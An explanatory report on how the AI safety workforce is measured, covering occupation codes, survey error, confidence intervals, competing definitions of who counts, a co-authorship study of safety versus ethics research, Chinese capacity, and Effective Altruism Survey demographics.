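# Data sources and surveys measuring who works in AI safety

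## Populations, lists and samples: how a workforce is measured

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, test models for dangerous abilities, and study how they work internally. Its policy staff draft standards and advise governments. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as the model evaluator METR, university groups, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Some work independently, often on grants that last a few months.

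Nobody keeps a register of people who work in AI safety. The work requires no license, and no professional body enrolls everyone who does it. Anyone who wants to know how many of them are women or what countries they live in has to combine information from community surveys, training programs' admission figures, staff pages and the author lists of papers.

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. EA took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, among people who wanted to give to charities that achieve more per dollar. Risks from AI later became one of its main causes, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. EA groups run conferences, an online forum and career advice, and EA donors have paid for a lot of safety research. EA channels are an easy way to reach people in AI safety, but a survey shared through them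 is much more likely to reach a regular forum reader than an engineer who moved over from computer security and has never heard of the forum.

### The missing occupation code

Official U.S. labor statistics don't count AI safety workers separately. Federal agencies must use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) when they publish occupational data, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The SOC has no entry for AI safety. The closest category for a technical researcher is probably "computer and information research scientists", described in *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, a page of the government database O*NET OnLine, as people who study "fundamental computer and information science as theorists, designers, or inventors". That description fits someone who designs databases equally well. Policy staff would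 be classified elsewhere, among lawyers, political scientists or managers.

The database divides some jobs more finely. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Systems Analysts* lists separate codes for penetration testers, blockchain engineers and digital forensics analysts, but none for AI safety. No AI safety code will produce figures soon, because the 2018 version of the SOC is still in force and the bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final new structure for 2027 and its first use for 2028. Public comments on the revision closed in August 2024, and a year later the bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025) reported that the committee in charge was still reviewing them.

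Government statisticians counted data scientists under the catch-all category "Mathematical Occupations - All Other" until the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) gained a code for them in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). Even a perfect code for AI safety work would leave two problems. The main US survey of employment by occupation pools three years of data, which is a long time in a young field. It also collects its answers from employers, so it would miss an independent researcher living on a grant.

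China updates its list more often and has added 121 occupations since 2019. The 11 it recognized in September 2026 include AI agent developers, but none of those named in Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) concerns AI safety.

AI workers in general are also hard to count. In April 2026, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that analysts who use occupation codes to select whole occupations include many people who build no AI and miss AI developers in other occupations. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to recognize job advertisements for people who develop AI systems, and found that only 52% of advertisements for data scientists qualified. They multiplied such shares by the number of people employed in each occupation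 and estimated that the United States has about 519,000 AI development workers. CSET's older definition, which includes whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many. People who count AI safety researchers also disagree about definitions.

### From the population to the recorded answer

*Introducing the Total Survey Error framework* (Pennay, 2014) sets out the steps that lead from a population to a survey figure, each of which can introduce error. The *target population* is the people the figure is meant to describe, such as everyone who did paid AI safety work in 2026. The *sampling frame* is the list or channel through which people can enter the data. The researcher draws a sample from the frame, some of the sample respond, and their responses become the dataset.

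A *coverage gap* is the part of the target population that the frame leaves out. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) built its headcount from a list of organizations, and one reader commented that they thought dozens were missing. The author replied that the ones the reader named had never come up in the search, and promised to work on adding them. Until they were added, their staff could not be counted. A frame can also count someone twice because two organizations list them, or include someone who left the field last year. Any of these errors matters for a headcount. A percentage suffers only if the missing people differ from the others on the thing being measured, and it is hard to rule out such a difference for gender or country.

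**Selection.** In a probability survey, the researcher picks people at random from a frame that covers nearly everyone. An *opt-in survey* is open to anyone who sees it, and nobody's chance of selection is known. In its guidance on good practice, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body of US pollsters, classes surveys that recruit "through social media or personal networks" as opt-in (AAPOR, 2022). Most surveys of AI safety workers recruit in roughly this way. Opt-in surveys also have a vaguer frame, and the polling company Gallup warns that the groups missing from opt-in panels are hard to define, let alone count. Dutwin (2025) adds that such panels often match known national figures fairly well but are less stable for particular subgroups. Dutwin runs a competing probability panel, which is a reason to give this claim somewhat less weight, but the warning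 matters for estimates about women or an ethnic minority within a small field.

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who received it but did not answer. The textbook chapter *Total Survey Error framework* defines it as the average among respondents minus the average in the whole sample. A low response rate does not create this bias by itself. If 10% of women and 10% of men answer, the estimated share of women will be right on average, even if there are few responses.

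*The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* examines how widening a survey's coverage tends to increase nonresponse. A researcher who emails only the staff of ten well-known safety organizations may get a good response rate, largely because the people least likely to answer were never on the list. A wider list would include more of these people and lower the response rate. The higher rate is therefore poor evidence that the narrower survey is better.

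Errors can also come from measurement, when the recorded answer differs from the fact it stands for. "Country" may mean where people live, where they hold citizenship or where their employer has its office. A researcher who spends one day a week on safety has to answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether they work on it. Staff pages rarely state anyone's gender, so an analyst who uses them has to guess it from names or photographs, and the guess is recorded in the same way as any other entry.

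Wolter, Pineau and colleagues, in *Total Survey Error Assessment for Sociodemographic Subgroups*, define total survey error as the gap between a survey's estimate and the true value in the population, including the effects of all these causes and of chance in who is sampled. Their definition excludes mistakes in deciding what to measure, so a survey with zero total error could still mislead a reader who had a different population in mind.

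### Stock and flow

The *stock* of a workforce is the people in it now, and the *flow* is the people who enter or leave over some period. In a field that many want to join, it also helps to count the people trying to enter. US statisticians measure stock and flow separately. The Congressional Research Service describes one monthly survey in which employers report how many people are on the payroll, and another in which they report how many they hired and lost. In AI safety, a staff list shows the stock, while a training program's applications show who wants to get in, including many who never will.

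The makeup of a field's newcomers can look quite different from that of its whole workforce for years. If a field of 1,000 people, 15% of them women, takes on 200 newcomers, 30% of them women, and nobody leaves, the share of women in the field rises to just 17.5%. The 30% figure is correct for newcomers, but applying it to the whole field would greatly overstate the share of women.

Researchers sometimes have data on job openings but want to know about existing jobs, or the reverse. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, for example, used job advertisements to estimate a headcount. They assumed that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs in an occupation as of advertised ones, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. Their results hint at how the mix of existing jobs can differ from the mix of advertised ones. Managers, such as vice presidents of engineering,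 make up a much larger share of the estimated workforce than of the advertisements, plausibly because companies fill many senior posts by promotion.

### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose 124 people answer a survey and 10% of them, about 12 people, are women. One more woman would raise the share by almost a percentage point. A different random sample of 124 people would have a somewhat higher or lower share. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers drew many random samples and computed the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

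The version in most introductory textbooks takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of respondents. Here it gives 4.7% to 15.3%. The method behaves badly when shares are small. If a survey of 124 people happened to include no women, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if the survey had proved that there are none. An interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids this:

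(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

Wilson's formula moves the observed share toward one half, by less as the sample grows, and then adds a margin on either side. For 124 respondents, 10% of them women, the interval is about 6% to 17%. For the survey with no women, it is 0% to 3%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many respondents.

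All of this assumes that chance alone decided who got into the sample. The interval doesn't account for a frame that misses people, unequal willingness to answer, or wrong entries. Opt-in surveys don't meet this assumption, and pollsters have argued about what to do. Langer (2026) quotes an AAPOR report that calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". Later guidance from AAPOR (2016) is more permissive and lists several ways to state the precision of such samples, including the ordinary random-sample formula. Gallup notes that AAPOR also cautions that these figures have limited value. An interval around an opt-in result is still useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because if chance alone could have produced the difference between two surveys, the difference needs no other explanation.

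### When women and men answer at different rates

Unequal response can do more damage than chance, and the arithmetic is simple. Let p be the true share of women, and let r_w and r_m be the response rates of women and men. Leaving other genders aside, the share of women among the respondents will on average be close to:

observed share = p·r_w / (p·r_w + (1 − p)·r_m)

If a field has 800 men and 200 women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women answer a survey, the respondents will be 320 men and 40 women. Women would then make up 11% of the respondents, although they are 20% of the field.

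A confidence interval does not account for this bias. With 124 respondents and 11% women, Wilson's interval runs from about 7% to 18% and misses the true 20%. With ten times as many respondents, it narrows to between roughly 9% and 13%, but the bias remains. Dominitz and Manski (2024) raise this objection to election polls, because pollsters publish a margin for sampling error although everyone knows that other errors exist. They propose a "total margin of error" that covers both kinds. It is based on the mean square error, which is the variance due to chance plus the square of the bias. In the example with 124 respondents, the typical error from chance is 2.8 percentage points and the bias is 8.9 points. The square root of the mean square error is therefore 9.3 points, nearly all of it due to bias.

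The ratio of women to men among respondents equals the ratio in the field multiplied by r_w/r_m, so only the ratio of the two response rates affects the result. The same formula accounts for unequal reach if each rate is the chance that a person both sees the survey and answers it. If women are two-thirds as likely as men to see a forum post advertising the survey, and equally likely to respond once they do, women will make up about 14% of respondents in a field that is 20% women.

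Nobody knows these rates for an opt-in survey, because nobody knows who saw the link. The formula can still show how much the result depends on them. Suppose a survey finds 10% women. The true share is about 18% if women were half as likely as men to end up in the data, and about 5% if they were twice as likely. To narrow that range, a researcher needs outside information, either to weight the answers (count some respondents more than others) or to estimate from overlapping lists how many people are on none of them.

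### The kinds of source

The same chain applies to data collected without a questionnaire. For a set of papers, the frame is whatever the search terms find, and it misses someone who has never published, much as a survey misses someone who never saw it.

| Kind of source | Who can enter | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA community surveys | Anyone who sees the link, mostly through EA channels | Respondents' own answers on gender, country, background and career | Miss safety workers outside EA and include many people who do other work |
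| Surveys of AI safety researchers | People on a contact list or in the field's online groups | Respondents' own answers, with more detail on their work | Few respondents, and unknown differences in who answers |
| Training program figures | Applicants to a program, or those it admits | Answers on application forms | Describe flow, and depend on the program's outreach and selection |
| Staff lists and professional profiles | People whom an employer lists or who keep a public profile | Name, job title and often location | Miss independent and unlisted workers; gender is usually a guess |
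| Publication records | Authors of papers that a search classes as AI safety | Name and the organization on the paper | Miss people who do not publish; an employer's country is not a person's origin |
| Official labor statistics | Mostly people on employers' payrolls | Occupation, pay and place of work | Have no code for AI safety, so serve only for comparison |

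## Who counts as an AI safety researcher

Each source in the table above depends on a decision about who belongs to the field. Defining AI safety as work to prevent serious harm doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, or whether people qualify by their intentions or by the subject of their work. Analysts usually pick a rule that their data let them apply rather than answer these questions in the abstract, and the rule affects how many people they find and who those people are.

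### Four rules and six people

Under the simplest rule, self-identification, anyone who says they work on AI safety counts. Surveys rely on this rule. Analysts don't have to judge anyone's research, but respondents interpret "AI safety" differently. An engineer who trains chatbots to refuse requests for malware may think of the job as security and answer no, while a student who has spent a few months reading about AI safety may answer yes.

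An employer rule counts everyone who works at a listed organization, or an estimated share of its staff. A 2025 headcount of this kind gave a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. The rule suits a nonprofit that works only on safety, but at a university or a large company, the analyst has to guess what fraction of people do safety work.

Under a publication rule, the analyst counts anyone listed as an author on a paper that a search or classifier labels as AI safety. One paper is usually enough, and a co-author who ran a single experiment counts as much as the person who conceived the project. The last common rule is to count people who received a safety grant or attended a safety training program. Funders and programs have exact records, but an analyst who uses them also adopts their selection committees' view of what AI safety is.

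Consider six invented people:

- A woman in Germany studies why image classifiers fail when someone slightly alters a picture. She calls her field machine learning.
- A woman in the United States writes policy memos at an AI company and never publishes. Her team is on the analyst's list of safety employers.
- A man in Brazil does unpaid research in the evenings and posts it on a forum. He has completed a part-time safety program.
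- A woman in Britain publishes on bias in hiring software. She doesn't regard this as AI safety, but her think tank is on the employer list because some of her colleagues study advanced AI.
- A man in Kenya is a red-teamer, which means that he tries to provoke dangerous answers from chatbots. He works on contract for a staffing firm and says he works in data services.
- A man at a university in Beijing publishes on how to stop language models from helping people build weapons. He regards this as AI safety.

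| Person | Self-identification | Employer | Published output | Funding or program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University robustness researcher (woman, Germany) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Company policy analyst (woman, United States) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unpaid independent researcher (man, Brazil) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fairness researcher (woman, Britain) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Contract red-teamer (man, Kenya) | No | No | No | No |
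| University researcher (man, China) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Total** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Women** | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| **Outside the US and Britain** | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

No rule covers more than half of the group, and nobody meets more than two rules. Depending on the rule, the share of women ranges from zero to 100%. Everyone who meets the employer rule lives in the United States or Britain, while nobody who meets the publication rule does. The result also depends on how the rules are combined. Five people meet at least one rule, and three of them are women. Three people meet two rules, and only one of them is a woman. The red-teamer meets none of the rules, although he may spend more hours a week looking for dangerous behavior in AI systems than anyone else in the table.

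An analyst can also change the result by changing one rule. If the literature search also covers fairness, the researcher in Britain joins the published-output column, which then has three people, two of them women. In real data no individual matters this much, but changing a rule can add or remove whole groups in the same way.

The man in Beijing meets the self-identification rule, but he will probably never see a survey that circulates only on English-language forums, and changing the definition won't fix that.

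### The boundary with AI ethics

The fairness researcher belongs to AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies bias, accountability, privacy and other harms, mostly from AI systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to separate AI ethics from AI safety using conference papers. They mainly studied how rarely researchers in the two fields work together, but their study is also a good test of how much a count depends on the scoring.

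They gathered 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on AI ethics or secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints, partly because these have not passed peer review. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, were not yet available.

Roytburg and Miller then filtered the collection twice. They first compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields and kept any paper that matched at least one, which left nearly 12,000 papers. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the keywords matched 68 of 75 safety papers and 60 of 75 ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they added a second filter, using Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check from each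 title and abstract whether the paper's main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The trial probably overstates how well the keywords work, because its safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. To check the second filter, two people reviewed 120 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, while one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two reviewers. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, but 111/120 is already 0.925 without that discount, so the true kappa must be lower, though the agreement is still high. A bigger limitation is that the second filter could only remove papers, so it could not recover any that the keywords missed.

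The study's instructions to the language model define AI safety as technical work to make advanced systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". Both these instructions and the keyword lists put AI governance under ethics. Someone who writes about treaties to limit dangerous AI would therefore count toward ethics in this study, although many lists of organizations would count them toward safety.

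Each remaining paper received a score:

score = safety keyword matches / (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 counts as pure safety, one that scores 0 counts as pure ethics, and anything between counts as mixed. The score depends only on the keywords, not on the category that the language model chose. One stray match is enough to make a paper mixed, and the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". Roytburg and Miller then combined the scores of each author's papers and sorted authors the same way.

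| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 20,690 |
| Authors of one paper | 8,401 (52.1%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 16,126 |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

The row for authors with one paper is the row above it minus the row below it. About 9% of these authors are mixed, close to the figure for papers, because an author with a single paper gets that paper's score. Among authors with two or more papers, the mixed share is 51%. The scoring would produce a high figure for this group almost regardless of how people behave, so the 51% doesn't show that half of established researchers work in both fields. For example, an author with nine pure safety papers and one pure ethics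 paper counts as mixed, just like an author with five of each.

If authors had no preference between the fields and each paper were a random draw from the collection, an author of two papers would have about a 20% chance (0.446²) of being safety only, a 21% chance (0.459²) of being ethics only, and a 59% chance of being mixed. Authors with more papers would be mixed even more often. The actual share of mixed authors is lower, at 51%, which suggests that authors tend to stay in one field, though many have at least one paper or keyword from the other.

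Depending on the cutoff, the same data contain 1,233 AI safety researchers (safety only, at least two papers), 9,634 (safety only, any number of papers) or 13,426 (safety only or mixed, any number of papers). The largest count is almost eleven times the smallest. All three span more than five years of publications and include students who have since left research, so none measures how many people work in AI safety today.

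Roytburg and Miller also examined who writes papers with whom, using only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations join two people from the same field. The share is lower for each field separately, at 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers'. The three percentages are consistent if every collaboration counted is between authors labeled safety or ethics. For each collaboration between the two fields, there would then be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%, would be within a field. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors, who are half of this network, or assigned each of them to a field. Either way, the 83.1% figure is weak evidence of how mixed authors collaborate.

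Other results in the paper suggest a real but incomplete boundary between safety and ethics researchers. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are somewhat closer to safety researchers than to one another.

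### Populations that counts tend to miss

Academics outside the dedicated safety organizations are probably the largest group missing from employer lists. Even the count of 9,634 safety-only authors is several times the 2025 headcount, although it uses a looser definition and many of these people wrote one relevant paper and moved on to other topics. In a tracker of three large machine learning conferences, only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organization or funder. Many of the other papers presumably come from ordinary university departments, which employer lists don't cover.

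Employees of AI companies are harder to find, because some do safety work that never becomes a paper and a company may not say which of its engineers do it. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, or 50 to 100 in total if there are ten such companies. CMLKevin and Sun, who run a Chinese AI safety community, hedge this estimate. They were also seeking donations and partners for a project to fill the gap, so they had some reason to see a shortage. Such estimates can also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

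Chinese researchers as a whole are a much bigger gap. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, counted 11 key research groups and nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. The 2026 edition counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The growth is hard to doubt, although the 2024 paper count is a six-month average and the later counts are for single months, which can be unusual. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 3.2 distinct authors per paper, and at that ratio the April papers would have about 180 authors. The true number is probably higher, since researchers are less likely to appear on several papers within a month than over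 five years.

An employer list can easily leave out people who do safety research at organizations with a different focus. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese bodies that do similar work to Western AI safety institutes, describes Shanghai AI Lab as a government-backed institution that exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry. Although safety is not its stated focus, the lab built a widely used platform for testing models, and EconoTimes reports that it co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's count. Counting only organizations with a safety mission would omit the lab, while counting its whole staff would add many people who don't work on safety.

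English keywords won't match a paper written in Chinese or Portuguese, and translating the keywords doesn't fully solve this. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both safety and security. In China, AI safety can also include political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions for testing whether models comply with a national standard. Some check whether a model treats advocating for human rights as a possible threat to state power. Someone in China whose job is to keep a chatbot's answers politically acceptable could therefore answer yes to a survey asking whether they work on AI safety.

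There may be many such people. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that help companies get onto the government list they must join before launching an AI product to the public. More than 6,000 companies are already on it. That figure counts companies, not safety staff, but each company had to deal with the safety rules, and some paid a vendor to do it. A research-based count excludes all of this work, while the broadest self-identification rule could include much of it.

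Government staff are easier to count, but the published figures don't fit together easily. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) gave Britain's AI Security Institute roughly 100 employees. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in its 2025 to 2026 annual report that the institute had grown to over 100 *technical* staff. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone there is technical, so the newspaper's number is probably imprecise or out of date. The Star describes a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies. People with these backgrounds may have no ties to the groups through which most safety surveys circulate.

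China has a self-described counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority has been innovation and economic growth. Whether people who represent the association abroad count as AI safety staff depends on whether the analyst classifies them by their institution's name or by their daily work.

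Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) rather than people can hide part-time workers. Forty researchers who each spend one day a week on safety count as eight FTEs. This measures effort fairly but misrepresents the field's makeup if women or people in poorer countries are more likely to work part-time. A search of conference papers can miss independent researchers, who often write for forums. They may be rarer in China than in the West. EconoTimes cites the writer Nick Corvino, who argues that limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time jobs restrict independent safety work there, and describes these researchers as having "basically no money".

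Counts of AI safety researchers can miss contractors. A company that hires a firm to red-team its model may not consider the testers its own staff, and the testing firm may not appear on any list of safety organizations. In government, the AI Security Institute's job advertisements mention secondments and consulting contracts, so its payroll may also omit some of the people who work there. The total number of contractors is unclear. If companies hire red-teamers in many countries to test models in local languages, leaving them out would make the field look less international than it is.

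Publication records also miss most operations and policy staff, such as those who run training programs, recruit researchers or brief legislators. Nearly half of the FTEs in the 2025 headcount were in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Whether to include them depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know who does the research can reasonably leave out an office manager, but should then not call the result the AI safety workforce.

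### Narrow and broad definitions

Someone who wants to know who is trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has good reason to prefer a narrow definition. Under Roytburg and Miller's instructions, a new way to make language models produce less harmful content counts as AI safety, even though the person who invents it may never have thought about human extinction. Suppose 1,000 people work on catastrophic risk, 20% of them women, and a broad definition adds 4,000 others, 30% of them women. The combined share is 28%, much closer to the added group's share than to the original group's. If one survey used the narrow definition and a later one used the broad definition, the share of women would appear to rise by eight points even if nobody had been hired.

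Datasets rarely record whether a person is concerned about catastrophe, so analysts use stand-ins, such as a job at a known organization or a grant from a known funder. Many of these stand-ins come from one social network. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early about superintelligent AI, and say effective altruism (EA) heavily influenced its direction. If an analyst looks for safety researchers through EA contacts and finds that most have EA ties, that result partly reflects how the analyst searched. The same search would miss the Beijing researcher in the table even if he worked full time on catastrophic risks.

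A broad definition based on the subject of the work avoids this circularity but introduces other biases. Two of the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller sampled exist largely for ethics research, and they supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The sample included no forum posts or company reports, although a good deal of safety work appears there.

Some people whom a broad definition adds would also object to being included. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument," common among critics of AI safety, that attention to speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that people, often from marginalized groups, already suffer. A broad definition would place a fairness researcher who holds this view in a field that she thinks does damage. Many people who study catastrophic risk would say that a count including her no longer measures what they asked about.

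The two sides disagree about whether AI safety is a subject or a shared concern, and research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) is awkward for both. Two people can run the same experiment, one because they fear biological weapons and the other because they want less abusive text online. A rule based on subject includes both people, while one based on concern includes only the first. Their papers may not reveal their motives, but a survey can include a question about them.

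Analysts can also keep the information others would need to draw the line elsewhere, such as a score for each person rather than a yes or no. Roytburg and Miller have promised to release their filtered data. With it, someone could check how many of the 2,328 mixed authors have many safety papers and only one on ethics, and decide whether to count them.

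## Effective altruism community surveys

The EA Survey has collected data on the gender, age, location and career plans of people in effective altruism since 2014. AI safety has drawn many of its workers from this community, but the survey is open to the whole movement, including people who work on malaria or chicken farming and people with ordinary jobs who donate part of their pay.

The survey began as a project of the nonprofit Rethink Charity, according to the reference page *Effective Altruism Survey*. The research organization Rethink Priorities now runs it and relies partly on donations. When Rethink Priorities appealed for money for the *2024 version of the EA Survey*, it already had a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund for half of what it needed.

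The 2024 wave appears to be the latest full one with published results. Rethink Priorities was still presenting findings from it in February 2026, when Ballan summarized them in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* A reader asked why there had been no 2025 survey. The survey team had said in 2025 that it planned a shorter survey that year and the next full one in 2026.

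### Who takes the survey

*Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited responses from anyone who broadly identified with EA or was "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely". The main section took about ten minutes. People who had taken part in 2022 and given their consent found some answers already filled in, and one randomly chosen respondent would get $1,000 to give to charity. Rethink Priorities also provided a link for sharing the survey. One local group organizer asked for the closing date to plan how to get members to respond.

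The survey is opt-in, so who takes it depends largely on which channels share the link. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents came from a direct email, 18.5% from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours and 14.6% from *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. When Rethink Priorities excluded respondents referred to the survey by 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of EA through that organization fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. The demographics report has no such check for gender or ethnicity.

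The channels through which people first hear of effective altruism (EA) differ in the gender and race of the people they reach. *Astral Codex Ten* was the first source for 9.9% of men and 3.4% of women. If men and women were equally likely to answer the question, women make up about 12% of the men and women who first heard of EA that way, and about 39% of those who first heard of it from someone they knew. Respondents who don't identify as White were more likely than White respondents to have first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours (22.4% versus 13.4%).

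Respondents also rate their own engagement with EA from 1 to 5. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), which reports on a separate survey that used the same question, gives the wording of the scale in the 2020 wave. Level 2 is for someone who has read a few articles or listened to a few podcasts. Level 4 is for someone who has, for example, attended an EA Global conference, and level 5 is for people "heavily involved" in the community, such as those who lead a local group or work at an EA-aligned organization. Rethink Priorities treats levels 4 and 5 as high engagement and levels 1 to 3 as low in most of its 2024 analyses.

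Rethink Priorities says it doesn't know how representative its sample is, because nobody knows the true composition of the EA community. It suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. These people are also less likely to work full time on a cause they consider important, so the survey probably overstates the share of the community that does such work.

### The 2024 respondents

The 2024 wave had 2,078 respondents. Of the 1,916 whose gender is in the results, 68.8% are men, 26.3% are women and 4.9% are non-binary or described themselves in another way. Of the 1,866 with a recorded race or ethnicity, 75% are White and about 10% are Asian, the next largest group. The median age is 31, and half had come across EA by age 24.

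Of the 2,078 respondents, 1,652 named the universities they had attended, and about 30% of these had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. That is roughly 24% of the whole sample, since the other 426 respondents either named no university or didn't attend one. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the top 200. Rethink Priorities thinks this is partly because EA groups have recruited heavily at universities such as Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard.

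The United States has the most respondents (34.4%), followed by the United Kingdom (13.5%), Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%). Another 32% live in Europe outside the UK, including Germany and the Netherlands, so with the UK counted, more respondents live in Europe than in the United States. Most respondents live outside the major hubs, with 6.7% in London, 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 3.8% in Washington, DC.

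Low- and middle-income countries account for about 7% of the sample, or some 145 people. About half of them, around 70 people, are in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines, which have more than three billion inhabitants combined. This is far too few respondents to infer much about who does AI safety work in China.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities also reported respondents' countries of origin for the first time. Of those living in the UK, 34.1% came from another country, compared with 12.4% in the US and 62% in Switzerland.

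City figures need particular care because an energetic organizer can get nearly every member of a local group to respond. Rethink Priorities warns that this could exaggerate or hide changes in a city's numbers. It also warns about ranking countries by respondents per inhabitant, because small countries have gone from the top ten in one wave to no respondents in another.

Ethnicity is hard to compare between countries because the answer options mainly follow American usage and may not fit how people describe themselves elsewhere. For example, a Brazilian and a German who both tick "White" may mean slightly different things.

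### Changes since 2014

The table gives the figures as Rethink Priorities published them with the 2024 results. The second column is the number of respondents with a recorded gender, which is smaller than the full sample. The ethnicity series starts in 2017.

| Wave | Gender recorded | Men | Women | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 1.6% | – |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% | – |
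| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 2.1% | 88.5% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2.4% | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 2.3% | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 4.5% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 4.9% | 75.0% |

The share of women rose by about seven points between 2014 and 2018 and has since fluctuated between 26% and 30%. People who joined EA recently are more likely to be women than those who joined early on. This may be because more women are joining or because women leave sooner, but Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between men's and women's dropout rates in the 2022 wave.

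The decline in the White share looks steadier, but it depends on how analysts process the answers. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* originally reported that 87% of respondents were White, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reported 76% a year later, a drop of 11 points. The later table shows a rise of one point between the same two waves. The differences probably come from how analysts treated blank answers and people who chose more than one category. In one early wave, 554 people who seemed to have skipped the question about race had taken a short version of the survey that didn't include it.

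Blank answers also affect the gender data. The 2020 wave had 2,166 valid responses, but the later table lists a gender for only 1,621 of them, so a quarter have no gender recorded. In 2024, the share was about 8%.

The number of respondents fell by roughly 40% between 2022 and 2024, perhaps partly because the community had become less active. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a post by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA's main conferences, engagement declined for two years before growing by 20–25% in 2025. But the 2022 sample was also unusually large, and the 2024 sample is about the size of those from 2019 and 2020.

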